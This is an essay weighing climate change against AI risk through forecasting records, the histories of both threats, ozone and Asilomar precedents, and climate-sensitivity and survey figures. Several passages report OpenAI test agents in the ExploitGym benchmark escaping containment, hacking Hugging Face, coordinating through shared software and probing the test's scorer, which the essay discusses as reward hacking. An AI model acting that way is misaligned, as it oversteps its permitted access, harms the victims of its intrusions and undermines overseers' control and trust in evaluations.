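A record of failed predictions is better evidence than a motive, and sceptics often cite the record of Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford. He began *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over", and wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed several million people in that decade, far fewer than he predicted. India, which he doubted would ever feed itself, increased its wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, mainly by planting new varieties. His admirers can't credit his warning with preventing the disaster, because India had imported 18,000 tonnes of the new seed two years before the book came out.

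The economist Julian Simon thought that a growing population would make resources cheaper, because more people would have more ideas. In 1980 he challenged his opponents to bet on the price of any raw materials they chose. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher after ten years, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower they would pay him. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

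Simon was right to expect people to find substitutes and new supplies, but he was also lucky with the timing. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most decades beginning after 1900. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, one of which was that 2002–2004 would be warmer than 1992–1994. They would have won on temperature, but Simon refused the bet, saying he wanted to bet on human welfare rather than physical conditions.

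Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to distrust his method, which was to extend a trend and ignore how people would respond to it. When food or copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and someone can make money by growing more wheat or replacing copper cable with glass fibre. Prices don't protect against externalities in this way, so Simon's optimism is more convincing about metals than about carbon dioxide or an AI system that is very profitable until it does serious damage.

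A person's bad forecasting record also gives little reason to doubt claims that rest on other evidence. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich correctly mentioned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was strengthening the greenhouse effect, and his mistake about wheat is a poor reason to doubt that. Al Gore, whom the Spectator columnist also cites, said in 2009 that the Arctic Ocean might lose all its summer ice within five to seven years. He was repeating an extreme estimate, as the IPCC had said two years earlier that this might happen in the later part of the century. His mistake is a reason to distrust him, and perhaps other politicians who pick the most frightening number available, more than it is a reason to distrust climate science.

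Confident sceptics have poor records too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander complains that the psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was, even as each new model appeared.

The reliability of a list of past panics also depends on how it was compiled. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment for a 2013 European Environment Agency report, and judged only four to be clear examples of needless regulation. Many of the others remained unsettled, so this does not prove that the alarms were justified, but critics had evidently been too quick to call them false.

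### Why survival proves little

Every past prediction that humanity would soon die out has been wrong, but this is weaker evidence against the next one than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a prediction that came true. Anyone alive to check would find the same record of failed predictions whether the risk of extinction was high or low.

Philosophers disagree about whether our own survival is evidence of how large our past risks were. John Leslie imagined a prisoner whom a large firing squad has missed. The prisoner could not have noticed any other outcome, but he would still have good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. If Leslie is right, survival is some evidence of safety, as Ord assumes when he argues from humanity's long survival of natural hazards.

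Even then, a short record is weak evidence. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of extinction since 1945 at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. Humanity's chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026 was about 44 percent on the first estimate and about 92 percent on the second. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one, so the higher one is far from ruled out. A risk of 1 percent a year, if it continued, would give humanity only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. The record provides no evidence about AI systems more capable than people, because nobody has yet lived alongside one.

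None of this makes a prediction of extinction more believable. It means only that people must judge the prediction by the reasons for it and by the same forecasters' predictions of smaller disasters, which would leave people alive to check them. In 2016 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and several colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that AI systems might find ways to earn rewards without doing what their designers wanted. By Breakthrough Journal's own account, the agents that hacked Hugging Face had learned to do this. Amodei and his colleagues deserve credit for that forecast, although what they predicted is far from extinction.

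## Whether one failing can explain both threats

We can test the claim that hubris, greed, competition or a lack of wisdom produced both climate change and AI risk as we would any other claim about causes. Suppose guests at a wedding fall ill and somebody blames the fish. If the first guest was sick before the fish arrived, the fish didn't start the illness. If guests who avoided the fish were just as sick, leaving it off the menu would not have prevented the illness. And if guests at another wedding ate fish from the same boat and stayed well, something else must have made the difference.

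The same three tests apply to a human failing: whether it was present when each threat began, whether people would have avoided the threat without it, and whether it also occurs where no such threat followed. To apply them, we need to know what people believed when they started burning coal and building computers, and what they did once they knew more.

### How warming became a known danger

People had been burning coal on a large scale in factories and steam engines for about a century before anyone calculated that this could warm the planet. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published a calculation in 1896, mainly to explain the ice ages. He came from a cold country and welcomed the prospect of warming. In a popular book of 1908, quoted in Distillations' *Future Calculations*, he looked forward to "ages with more equable and better climates" and larger harvests.

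Arrhenius also thought there was plenty of time. By 1904 he believed that industry might noticeably change the air within a few centuries, according to NASA Earth Observatory. *The Sky is Rising!* (Archer and Pierrehumbert, 2011) reports that he expected carbon dioxide to take 1,000 years to double. This was a reasonable guess given his assumption that people would keep burning coal at about the same rate. But fossil fuel emissions rose from about 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the 1890s to 37.4 billion in 2024.

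In 1938 the English engineer Guy Callendar argued that carbon dioxide from fuel was already building up and warming the earth. In a passage reproduced in Raw Story's *How the burning of fossil fuels was linked to a warming world*, he wrote that burning fossil fuel was "likely to prove beneficial to mankind". He expected it to help farmers in cold regions, make plants grow faster and keep the glaciers away. Archer and Pierrehumbert say that he was astonished that people could change the air at all, and that he assumed emissions would stay constant, when they have grown exponentially.

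President Lyndon Johnson received what Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* calls the first official warning from scientists to policy-makers, in an appendix to the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965). Some 15,000 measurements in Hawaii and at the South Pole had shown that carbon dioxide in the air had risen by 1.36 percent in five years. About half of what people emitted was staying in the air. The advisers wrote that humanity was "unwittingly conducting a vast geophysical experiment". They thought that carbon dioxide might rise by 25 percent by 2000, which could warm the surface by 0.6 to 4°C, and that the changes "could be deleterious".

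They suggested research into cooling the planet deliberately, for example by scattering small reflective particles over the tropical oceans, but did not conclude that people should burn less fuel. They estimated that making the earth 1 percent more reflective might cost about $500 million a year, which they didn't consider excessive.

The advisers said that nobody could yet usefully predict the effects, but within about fifteen years Exxon's scientists were making good predictions. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every projection they could find in the company's internal documents and published research from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. Of the 16 projections they found, 12 came from models that Exxon's own scientists had built or run. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming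 per decade.

Ten of the 16 projections (63 percent) were consistent with the later record. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of a single forecast, and if each set of forecasts counts only once, 10 of 12 (83 percent) were consistent. A projection can also go wrong because people burn more or less fuel than expected, which is not a mistake about the climate. When Supran and colleagues corrected for this, 75 percent were consistent by either count.

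They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent means a perfect forecast and zero means it did no better than predicting no change. The average was 67 percent. The projections of James Hansen, the NASA scientist who warned the US Congress about warming in 1988, scored between 38 and 66 percent, depending on the scenario.

A 1982 briefing with one of the better projections circulated widely among Exxon's managers, but in 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". Supran and two colleagues had a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which supports climate campaigns, and two of the three had given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies. Readers may therefore want to be careful with the researchers' judgements about Exxon's motives, but anyone can compare the projections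 with measured temperatures.

So global warming began as an unforeseen by-product and became a known one. This matters because about four-fifths of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels has been released since the presidential advisers' report. By the advisers' figures, people released about 324 billion tonnes of it from 1860 to 1959. At the 2024 rate, that would take less than nine years.

### How AI risk was foreseen from the start

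The history of AI is almost the opposite. In 1951, when the world had only a few electronic computers, the British mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip humans, and that we should expect them at some stage "to take control". In a radio talk that year, he mentioned switching off the power at strategic moments to keep them subservient. In 1960, Norbert Wiener used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to warn, in part, that people might be unable to interfere with a fast machine once it was running.

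In 1965 the statistician Irving John Good wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He thought human survival depended on building one soon. In 1998 he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

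Many of the people building AI have expressed similar fears. In February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to "pace the frontier". Exxon's managers publicly played down a danger that their scientists described in private, whereas the heads of AI companies have warned of the danger publicly and kept building AI.

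Some researchers think that fears about AI are groundless. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, argue that nobody knows how to build AGI, and that it is pure speculation to expect AI systems to work it out for themselves. If they are right, there is no AI threat to explain. But it is still a historical fact that people forecast danger from AI early, whether or not they were correct.

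### What the two histories do to each explanation

People didn't foresee climate change when they began causing it, but they warned of AI risk decades before anyone could build a machine worth worrying about. Someone who blames the wisdom gap might reply that wisdom also requires institutions that can act on a warning. Both threats began without such institutions, but nearly every new danger does, so their absence alone doesn't explain why only some dangers grow.

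Hubris is a poor explanation for how global warming began. Before the middle of the twentieth century, most people, including scientists, did not believe that humans could affect something as vast as the climate. They underestimated human power, which is nearly the opposite of hubris. The popes mean something broader, an outlook that treats the world as raw material, and many Victorian mine owners had that outlook. But even an owner who deeply respected nature would have had no reason to leave his coal in the ground, because he didn't know that burning it would warm the climate.

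Hubris fits climate change better after 1965, when the presidential advisers learned that technology was unintentionally changing the climate and proposed deliberately changing it back. It fits AI from early on, at least for people who think the technology could kill everyone but still believe they are the right ones to build it.

Competition was present early in both histories. British mill owners had competitors when they turned to steam, and in May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it might be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". But removing competition would not have prevented global warming, because billions of families would still have burned coal to keep warm.

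AI might still have arrived without competition, though probably more slowly. In 2015 Hinton told Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Such curiosity is hardly a vice, and it has little to do with why people burn coal.

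Greed explains some of the delay in dealing with climate change. If Exxon had publicized its projections in 1982 and supported limits on fuel, governments might have acted sooner. But Hansen warned of the danger in 1988 and the IPCC published its first report two years later, so for most of the past four decades people have been able to learn about it without Exxon's files.

A failing can be a cause of a threat even if the threat would have arisen without it. If two arsonists light fires at opposite ends of a house, and either fire would have burned it down, both arsonists helped to destroy it, even though it would have burned down without either one of them. Similarly, greed, competition and curiosity may all have helped to produce AI risk even if any two of them would have been enough. This is a good defence of the claim that a failing contributed to both threats, but not of the claim that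 one failing explains them.

### Two dangers that people contained

Human beings have had the same nature throughout, so it is worth asking about dangers that they handled better.

Thomas Midgley, an American chemist, developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safe coolant for refrigerators around 1930. He was so sure they were safe that he inhaled some in front of an audience and blew out a candle with it. Like carbon dioxide, CFCs had an effect on the atmosphere that nobody had foreseen. They destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The manufacturers resisted regulation for years after chemists warned of the damage. Yet governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production by half, and in 1990 to end it. Every UN member state has since joined the protocol.

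The treaty succeeded partly because it was cheap. CFCs had fairly few uses, a small number of companies made most of them, and substitutes were within reach. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and would be worth well over $1 trillion to Americans even if no other country joined, mostly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. If the estimate was even roughly right, the United States was better off cutting CFCs regardless of what other countries did, unlike the ten states in the emissions game. To draw in countries with less to gain, the treaty restricted trade with those that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change.

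Historians disagree about how much credit the companies deserve. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Some say the evidence persuaded it, and others say it expected to make more money from patented substitutes than from an old product that anyone could make. Neither explanation requires DuPont to have become less ambitious or less competitive. The success was also incomplete, because many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to reduce those as well.

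Ozone depletion is only partly a counterexample to the common-source claim, because a threat did follow when people released a product without knowing what it would do, as they had with coal. Someone who blames hubris can fairly count this as a further case. But people were able to stop before the worst happened, without a change in attitude.

The 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, is a closer match for AI because it dealt with a danger that scientists had imagined before it could occur. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, producing what is called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg was planning to insert genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a relative of human gut bacteria. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, and he put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere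 to hold off on the riskiest work, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar the following February and replaced the pause with rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more precautions it needed, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They also ruled out a few experiments entirely. The US National Institutes of Health turned much of this into guidelines in 1976.

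The biologists were ambitious, and Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980. But the pause lasted only months and left most of their work unaffected. The field was so small that its leading members knew one another, and many of them relied on grants that the funding agency could withhold. There was also hardly any industry yet. Once there was money to be made, the rules became harder to uphold. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory that was competing with others to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that officials had not yet certified. It later destroyed the results.

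It is doubtful that Asilomar prevented anything. The experiments proved much safer than people had feared, and the authorities began relaxing the rules within a few years. James Watson, who helped to discover the structure of DNA and had signed the call for a pause, later considered the pause a mistake. Others complain that the scientists chose questions they could answer themselves and left out biological weapons. The Soviet Union sent scientists to the meeting while it was starting a secret programme to use the new genetics in weapons. So Asilomar is good evidence that ambitious people can pause for a while when they are worried, but weak evidence that a pause can restrain a government determined to ignore it.

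Pride and rivalry were present in both of these cases, as they were in the histories of coal and AI, so they cannot explain why the outcomes differed. The differences that mattered for ozone and recombinant DNA were how much people had to give up, how many had to agree, and whether someone could penalise those who refused. Of the failings that people blame for both threats, competition comes closest to explaining the outcomes, because its strength depends on these conditions.

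The popes could reply that if everyone overcame pride, perhaps no technology would be dangerous for long, just as a room without oxygen never catches fire. That may be true, but people have never overcome pride, and they still stopped making CFCs.

### Who counts as "we"

Many writers attribute the failing to humanity as a whole. In *The geology of mankind?*, Malm and Hornborg (2014) object to this habit in discussions of the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch in which human activity shapes the planet. They criticise the story that people discovered how to control fire and that this talent of the species eventually led to the coal-burning economy. They argue that humankind in general neither created that economy nor keeps it going. They also think that explaining the problem in terms of the species discourages action.

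Their reply is convincing about causes. People have used fire for hundreds of thousands of years, and most societies that used it never built a steam engine, so control of fire can't by itself explain what happened in Britain around 1800. *Delusions about the human in the Anthropocene* adds that everyone is blamed in the usual story, even though it starts with James Watt's steam engine and so with the industrialisation of Europe.

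Figures on fuel production suggest that a smaller group is responsible. The Carbon Majors database, maintained by the think tank InfluenceMap, assigns emissions to the companies and states that produce oil, gas, coal and cement. Inside Climate News reported its latest results in January 2026 in *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. Five years earlier, half came from 38 companies. The 178 producers in the database account for 70 percent of fossil carbon dioxide since the Industrial Revolution, and 22 of them account for a third.

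These shares are less damning than they sound because they include emissions from burning the fuel a company sells, as well as from its own operations, as InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* explains. When a commuter drives to work, her car's emissions count towards the petrol producer's share. That is fair if the producer lobbied against a railway she would have used, but less fair if she drives because she likes it.

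Emissions data also weaken the argument that capitalism or corporate greed is to blame. According to Inside Climate News, the five largest emitters in 2024 were all state-controlled, including Saudi Aramco and Coal India, and they produced 18 percent of total emissions. The five largest investor-owned companies, including ExxonMobil, Shell and BP, produced 5.5 percent. A state company may still be greedy on behalf of its government, and 17 of the 20 largest emitters belonged to countries that opposed a plan to phase out fossil fuels at the UN climate summit in 2025. But a minister who wants cheap electricity for poor voters has a different motive from a chief executive who wants a higher share price.

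"Humanity" is an even worse description of the people who create AI risk than of those who cause climate change. Fewer than ten companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train the most capable systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven of them in summer 2025 for their preparations against existential risk. Anthropic's D was the highest, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies failed. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and grades strictly, but the companies themselves were claiming they would achieve AGI within a decade.

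Customers also share less of the responsibility for AI risk than for climate change. Oil does most of its damage to the climate when customers burn it, so they take part in the harm, but an AI system could escape control before anyone has bought it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own tests, and the public contributed only by paying for the company's other products.

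None of the AI companies is on the list of fuel producers. The two groups share some investors, since MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up partly with its oil wealth, has put money into OpenAI and xAI. But someone who traces both threats to particular people will mostly name different people for each, who worked in different periods and knew different things.

### Data centres

The two threats share one physical source, the data centres full of computers on which companies train and run AI. Much of the electricity these centres use comes from power stations that burn coal or gas.

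The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. Most of this went to ordinary computing, such as storing files and streaming films, but AI's share has been growing fast. The agency put the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly 0.5 percent of global emissions from fossil fuels. Oxford University Press's *The real existential threat of AI* gives a figure of up to 3.9 percent of greenhouse gas emissions, but that covers information technology in general, including phones and networks. It also notes that using a large model for a year generally takes more energy than training it.

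Hattiangadi and colleagues think the race to build AGI is more dangerous for its effect on the climate than for anything AGI might do. They say that AI's energy demand will reach 3 percent of global consumption by 2030, mostly from fossil fuels. The figure is plausible as the share of electricity used by all data centres, including those that don't run AI. The International Energy Agency has forecast that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours that year, just under 3 percent of the world's electricity, but electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The agency also expected renewable sources to supply nearly half of the growth in data centres' demand.

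If coal, the dirtiest fuel, instead supplied all of the extra 530 terawatt-hours, it would add about half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.4 percent of the 2024 total. If data centres tripled their present emissions and kept them there for thirty years, they would warm the planet by less than 0.01°C, based on the IPCC's estimate of warming per tonne. That is far too little to make AI one of the main causes of climate change. It is still a real harm, especially when the world needs emissions to fall quickly, and it can be serious for people who live near a new gas plant.

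AI might also reduce emissions, for example by helping engineers run power grids more efficiently, though nobody yet knows whether it will prevent more emissions than it causes. A company can deal with the emissions from AI by buying clean power, but a data centre that ran entirely on solar panels and batteries could still train a system that its makers were unable to control.

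## How well each danger is known, and which is greater

Scientists can calculate roughly how much a tonne of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but nobody can calculate how much danger a new AI system adds. A danger can be poorly understood and still be large, so we can't conclude from this difference that climate change is the greater danger. In 1850, for example, doctors knew far more about broken legs than about cholera, which killed many more people.

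### From carbon dioxide to temperature

The IPCC's *Working Group I*, which assesses the physical science, published a simple formula in 2001 for the heat that extra carbon dioxide traps:

F = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

Here C₀ is the original concentration of carbon dioxide, C is the new one, and ln is the natural logarithm. F is the radiative forcing, the extra energy the planet takes in, measured in watts per square metre. If carbon dioxide doubles, C/C₀ is 2, its logarithm is 0.693, and F is 3.7. The IPCC's best estimate from more detailed studies, whose results ranged from 3.5 to 4.1, is also 3.7.

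Because of the logarithm, every doubling has the same effect, whether from 280 to 560 parts per million or from 560 to 1,120. The air held about 280 parts per million before the Industrial Revolution and holds about 425 now, which gives a forcing of 2.2 watts, or 60 percent of the effect of a doubling. The formula is an approximation. Etminan (2016) found that a newer version gives almost the same result for 1750 to 2011 but about 10 percent more at 2,000 parts per million, a level nobody expects this century.

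It is harder to calculate how much the surface warms in response. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and climate models still give different predictions of how clouds will change. Scientists combine these effects in one number, the equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause once the oceans had finished warming.

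The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 3°C. It considers a figure between 2.5 and 4°C likely (at least two chances in three) and one between 2 and 5°C very likely (at least nine in ten). Its previous assessment gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and no best estimate. Today's concentration would produce about 60 percent of the warming from a doubling, or 1.8°C, whereas the planet has warmed by about 1.4°C so far. The two figures can differ because the oceans are still catching up, other greenhouse gases add some warming, and particles of pollution reflect some sunlight away.

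The UN Environment Programme combines such calculations with what governments are doing. Its October 2026 report, as described in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. It projects 2.6°C if governments keep their latest pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The outlook is worse than the previous year's, but not because of any change in the physics. A co-author quoted in Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* attributed the worse outlook to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and upward revisions of past emissions.

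A good test of such projections is how well earlier ones matched the temperatures that followed. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to models published between 1970 and 2007. According to Skeptical Science, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements, while four were too warm and three too cool. But nearly half of the 17 were based on emissions quite different from actual emissions. James Hansen's main 1988 projection, for example, was too warm partly because he could not know how far the Montreal Protocol would cut CFCs. The paper therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing, and on that measure 14 of the 17 were consistent with the measurements.

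Scientists can predict how the climate will respond much better than they can predict how people will behave, and a forecast for 2100 needs both predictions. The IPCC expects 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by late this century with intermediate emissions, and 3.3 to 5.7°C with very high emissions.

### From temperature to catastrophe

The number of deaths from warming can't be calculated from temperature alone. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, gives the example of Caracol, a Maya city that experienced two similar droughts. It survived one with few signs of trouble, but the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis, apparently because war and inequality had already weakened the city. Estimating how many people 3°C of warming would kill therefore requires predicting harvests, wars and governments as well as the weather.

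Kemp complains that researchers have neglected the worst cases. In a survey of IPCC authors by the journal *Nature*, more than 60 percent expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, yet fewer than 10 percent of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports concern warming that large. He and ten colleagues had made the same complaint in *Climate Endgame* (2022), which calls for research on extreme warming, mass deaths, the fragility of societies, and how climate change might combine with other disasters. They estimated that, if emissions and population both grow quickly, about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now.

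The forcing formula helps explain why they worry about unlikely outcomes. At 700 parts per million, carbon dioxide would have doubled about 1.3 times, which means 4°C of eventual warming if the climate sensitivity is 3°C, but 6°C if it is a little over 4.5°C. Kemp cites an estimated chance of about 10 percent of exceeding 6°C at that concentration, and says that newer evidence would lower it slightly. He also gives an 18 percent chance that a doubling would bring 4.5°C or more. That figure looks too high, because the IPCC's likely range leaves at most about a 17 percent chance of more than 4°C, assuming that high and low errors are equally probable.

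Katherine Richardson, a Copenhagen professor who studies the limits of the earth's systems, told Harlan that we don't know whether people could thrive in a world two or three degrees warmer. Most human progress since the Stone Age has taken place within a narrow range of temperatures. She also said that we might lose control of the warming, which is how people usually talk about AI.

Estimates of the chance that warming could end humanity are educated guesses. Kemp compares two popular books based on much the same science. Mark Lynas concludes that 5 or 6°C of warming could lead to human extinction, while David Wallace-Wells expects people to survive any foreseeable warming. Climate science is far ahead of AI research in predicting what will happen to the planet, but its lead is much smaller in predicting whether humans will survive.

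### What people can measure in AI

AI's closest equivalent to the forcing formula is a scaling law. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as developers train it with more computing power, by about a tenth for every tenfold increase. But nobody has a formula for predicting from this error what a model can do, let alone whether it will do harm.

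Developers measure abilities with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks they can score. A benchmark shows what a system can do when asked, but not what it will do unasked, which matters most to people who fear loss of control. In July 2026, though, a benchmark called ExploitGym revealed both. In ExploitGym, a program has to exploit security flaws that the testers have planted inside closed-off virtual computers. Hattiangadi and colleagues write that OpenAI had trained its models to be highly persistent and left them running for weeks without enough supervision. The models exploited real flaws outside the test and hacked Hugging Face.

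The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) says that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, formed an army, using shared software as a message board to exchange some 70,000 messages. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, found that about 700 of the agents took part in it and that they seemed to be mainly seeking information on how the test's scorer worked.

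People draw very different conclusions from this. The Spectator Australia reports that one of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, considers it more than halfway to a full takeover. That is hard to assess, because there is no agreed way to measure progress toward a takeover, and the second half may be much harder than the first. These agents did not have to keep control of anything after people noticed them.

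Hattiangadi and colleagues go too far in the other direction. They say the facts don't support the claim that more capable models will probably destroy humanity. In their view, the models lack intentions and were only "reward hacking", or doing a task in a way the designers didn't intend, which even a robot vacuum cleaner may do. But the harm from reward hacking depends on what the program can do, and a program that can hack a company can do more harm than a vacuum cleaner.

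They are right that OpenAI was careless, but careless companies are part of the danger, because the same companies will run the more capable models too. The attack is also evidence that advanced AI is hard to control, if it was more likely to happen in a world where that is true. Suppose such an incident was 90 percent likely by now if control is hard, and 30 percent likely if control is easy. Someone who had put the chance that control is hard at 20 percent should then raise it to about 43 percent. These numbers are invented, and hard to control does not mean fatal, but the incident would provide no evidence only if it were equally likely in both cases.

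### Surveys and forecasts

Figures for the probability of an AI catastrophe most often come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. The Spectator Australia quotes the survey's mean of 14.4 percent and median of 5 percent as the chance of losing all humanity "very soon". But the survey question covered the next hundred years, and it included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The column also says that climate scientists don't put the odds of human extinction by 2040 at 25 percent. Dario Amodei doesn't either, since the 25 percent that the column reports from him is the chance of things going "really, really badly".

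The survey's results are inconsistent, which is a reason not to rely on its numbers. The organisers randomly gave researchers different versions of the question. One group gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power from AI by any route. Another group, asked only about cases where people cannot control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 percent, although the first question already covered those cases. The researchers as a group also gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Most jobs consist of tasks, so a gap of 69 years suggests that many people had not thought hard about either question. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more eager to reply.

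Other forecasters give lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group, held a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", forecasters with excellent records on political and economic questions, tried to persuade one another. By the end, the median AI expert estimated a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.38 percent.

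AI forecasts have a poor record in both directions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recent forecasters have usually underestimated progress. In 2021 a group of professional forecasters predicted that by mid-2022 the best AI would solve about 13 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, and it solved 50 percent. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

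The institute later checked the short-term predictions and found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy and how much they worried about AI in the long run, so the results don't show that the more frightened forecasters are right about extinction. This is the biggest difference from climate science, where a model's success at predicting the past few decades is a reason to trust its projections for the next few.

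The top of the IPCC's very likely range for climate sensitivity is two and a half times the bottom. Amodei's estimate of AI risk is about 66 times the median superforecaster's, though they were not estimating quite the same thing. Bhattacharya and Bera call the usual figures of 10 to 25 percent "unscientific in their mathematical basis" but say people should take them seriously. That seems fair, since a guess by informed people is still some evidence, especially when it goes against their commercial interests.

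### Does ignorance make the danger small?

Hattiangadi and colleagues think any rational estimate of p(doom) should be minuscule. They are replying to a paper by Alan Chan and others, including Hinton, which predicts that AI companies will have fully automated their own research by 2028 and that superhuman AI will quickly follow. Hattiangadi and colleagues object that progress might stall without better hardware, better data or some new discovery about the mind. But their main argument is that no human or machine knows how to build AGI.

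These are good reasons to doubt the date of 2028, but much weaker reasons for a tiny p(doom), which usually covers decades or a century. At one point the critics call the claim that AGI is close "highly uncertain", which does not mean it is improbable. It is strange to be almost certain that AGI won't arrive if nobody knows enough to say that it will.

People have often failed to do what they didn't know how to do, but sometimes they have succeeded. Physicists have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s, and none yet sells electricity. Fission came much faster. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected a source of power from splitting atoms was talking moonshine. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain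 reaction a remote possibility, meaning about ten percent, and his colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi's team had a reactor running in Chicago in 1942.

Building an intelligent machine may also take less understanding than Hattiangadi and colleagues suppose. In 2017 the company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess and let it play against itself for a few hours, after which it could beat the best chess program of the day. Its makers could not have explained how to play that well, but they knew a method by which it could learn. People can therefore make a machine better than themselves at something without knowing how to be that good, though this doesn't show that AGI is near, because chess is a tiny subject compared with everything people know.

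Suppose that a superhuman AI, if anyone built one, would have a one in five chance of destroying humanity or taking permanent control from it. The danger over the next century would then be below one in a thousand only if the chance of anyone building such an AI in that time were below one in 200. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and several are openly trying to build AGI. They may well fail, but our ignorance of how to build it cannot justify 99.5 percent confidence that they will. The danger could also be low if a superhuman AI would be easy to control, but that claim needs its own evidence.

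Ignorance doesn't justify a high probability either. Anyone can make up a scenario in which a machine destroys the world, and we can't give each one a ten percent chance just because nobody has refuted it.

### Which danger is greater?

Hinton called AI more urgent partly because he thought people know how to stop climate change. Daniel quotes him as saying that the answer is to "just stop burning carbon", whereas with AI it isn't clear what anyone should do. But AI has an equally simple answer, which is to stop building it, and Hinton called even a pause "utterly unrealistic". Nobody has found it easy to stop burning carbon either, and greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were about the same as in 2024.

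People can replace coal with solar panels, but nobody yet knows how to make a safe superhuman AI. This is a good reason to spend more on AI safety research, as Hinton wanted. Having no remedy makes a danger harder to escape, but it does not show that AI is the larger danger.

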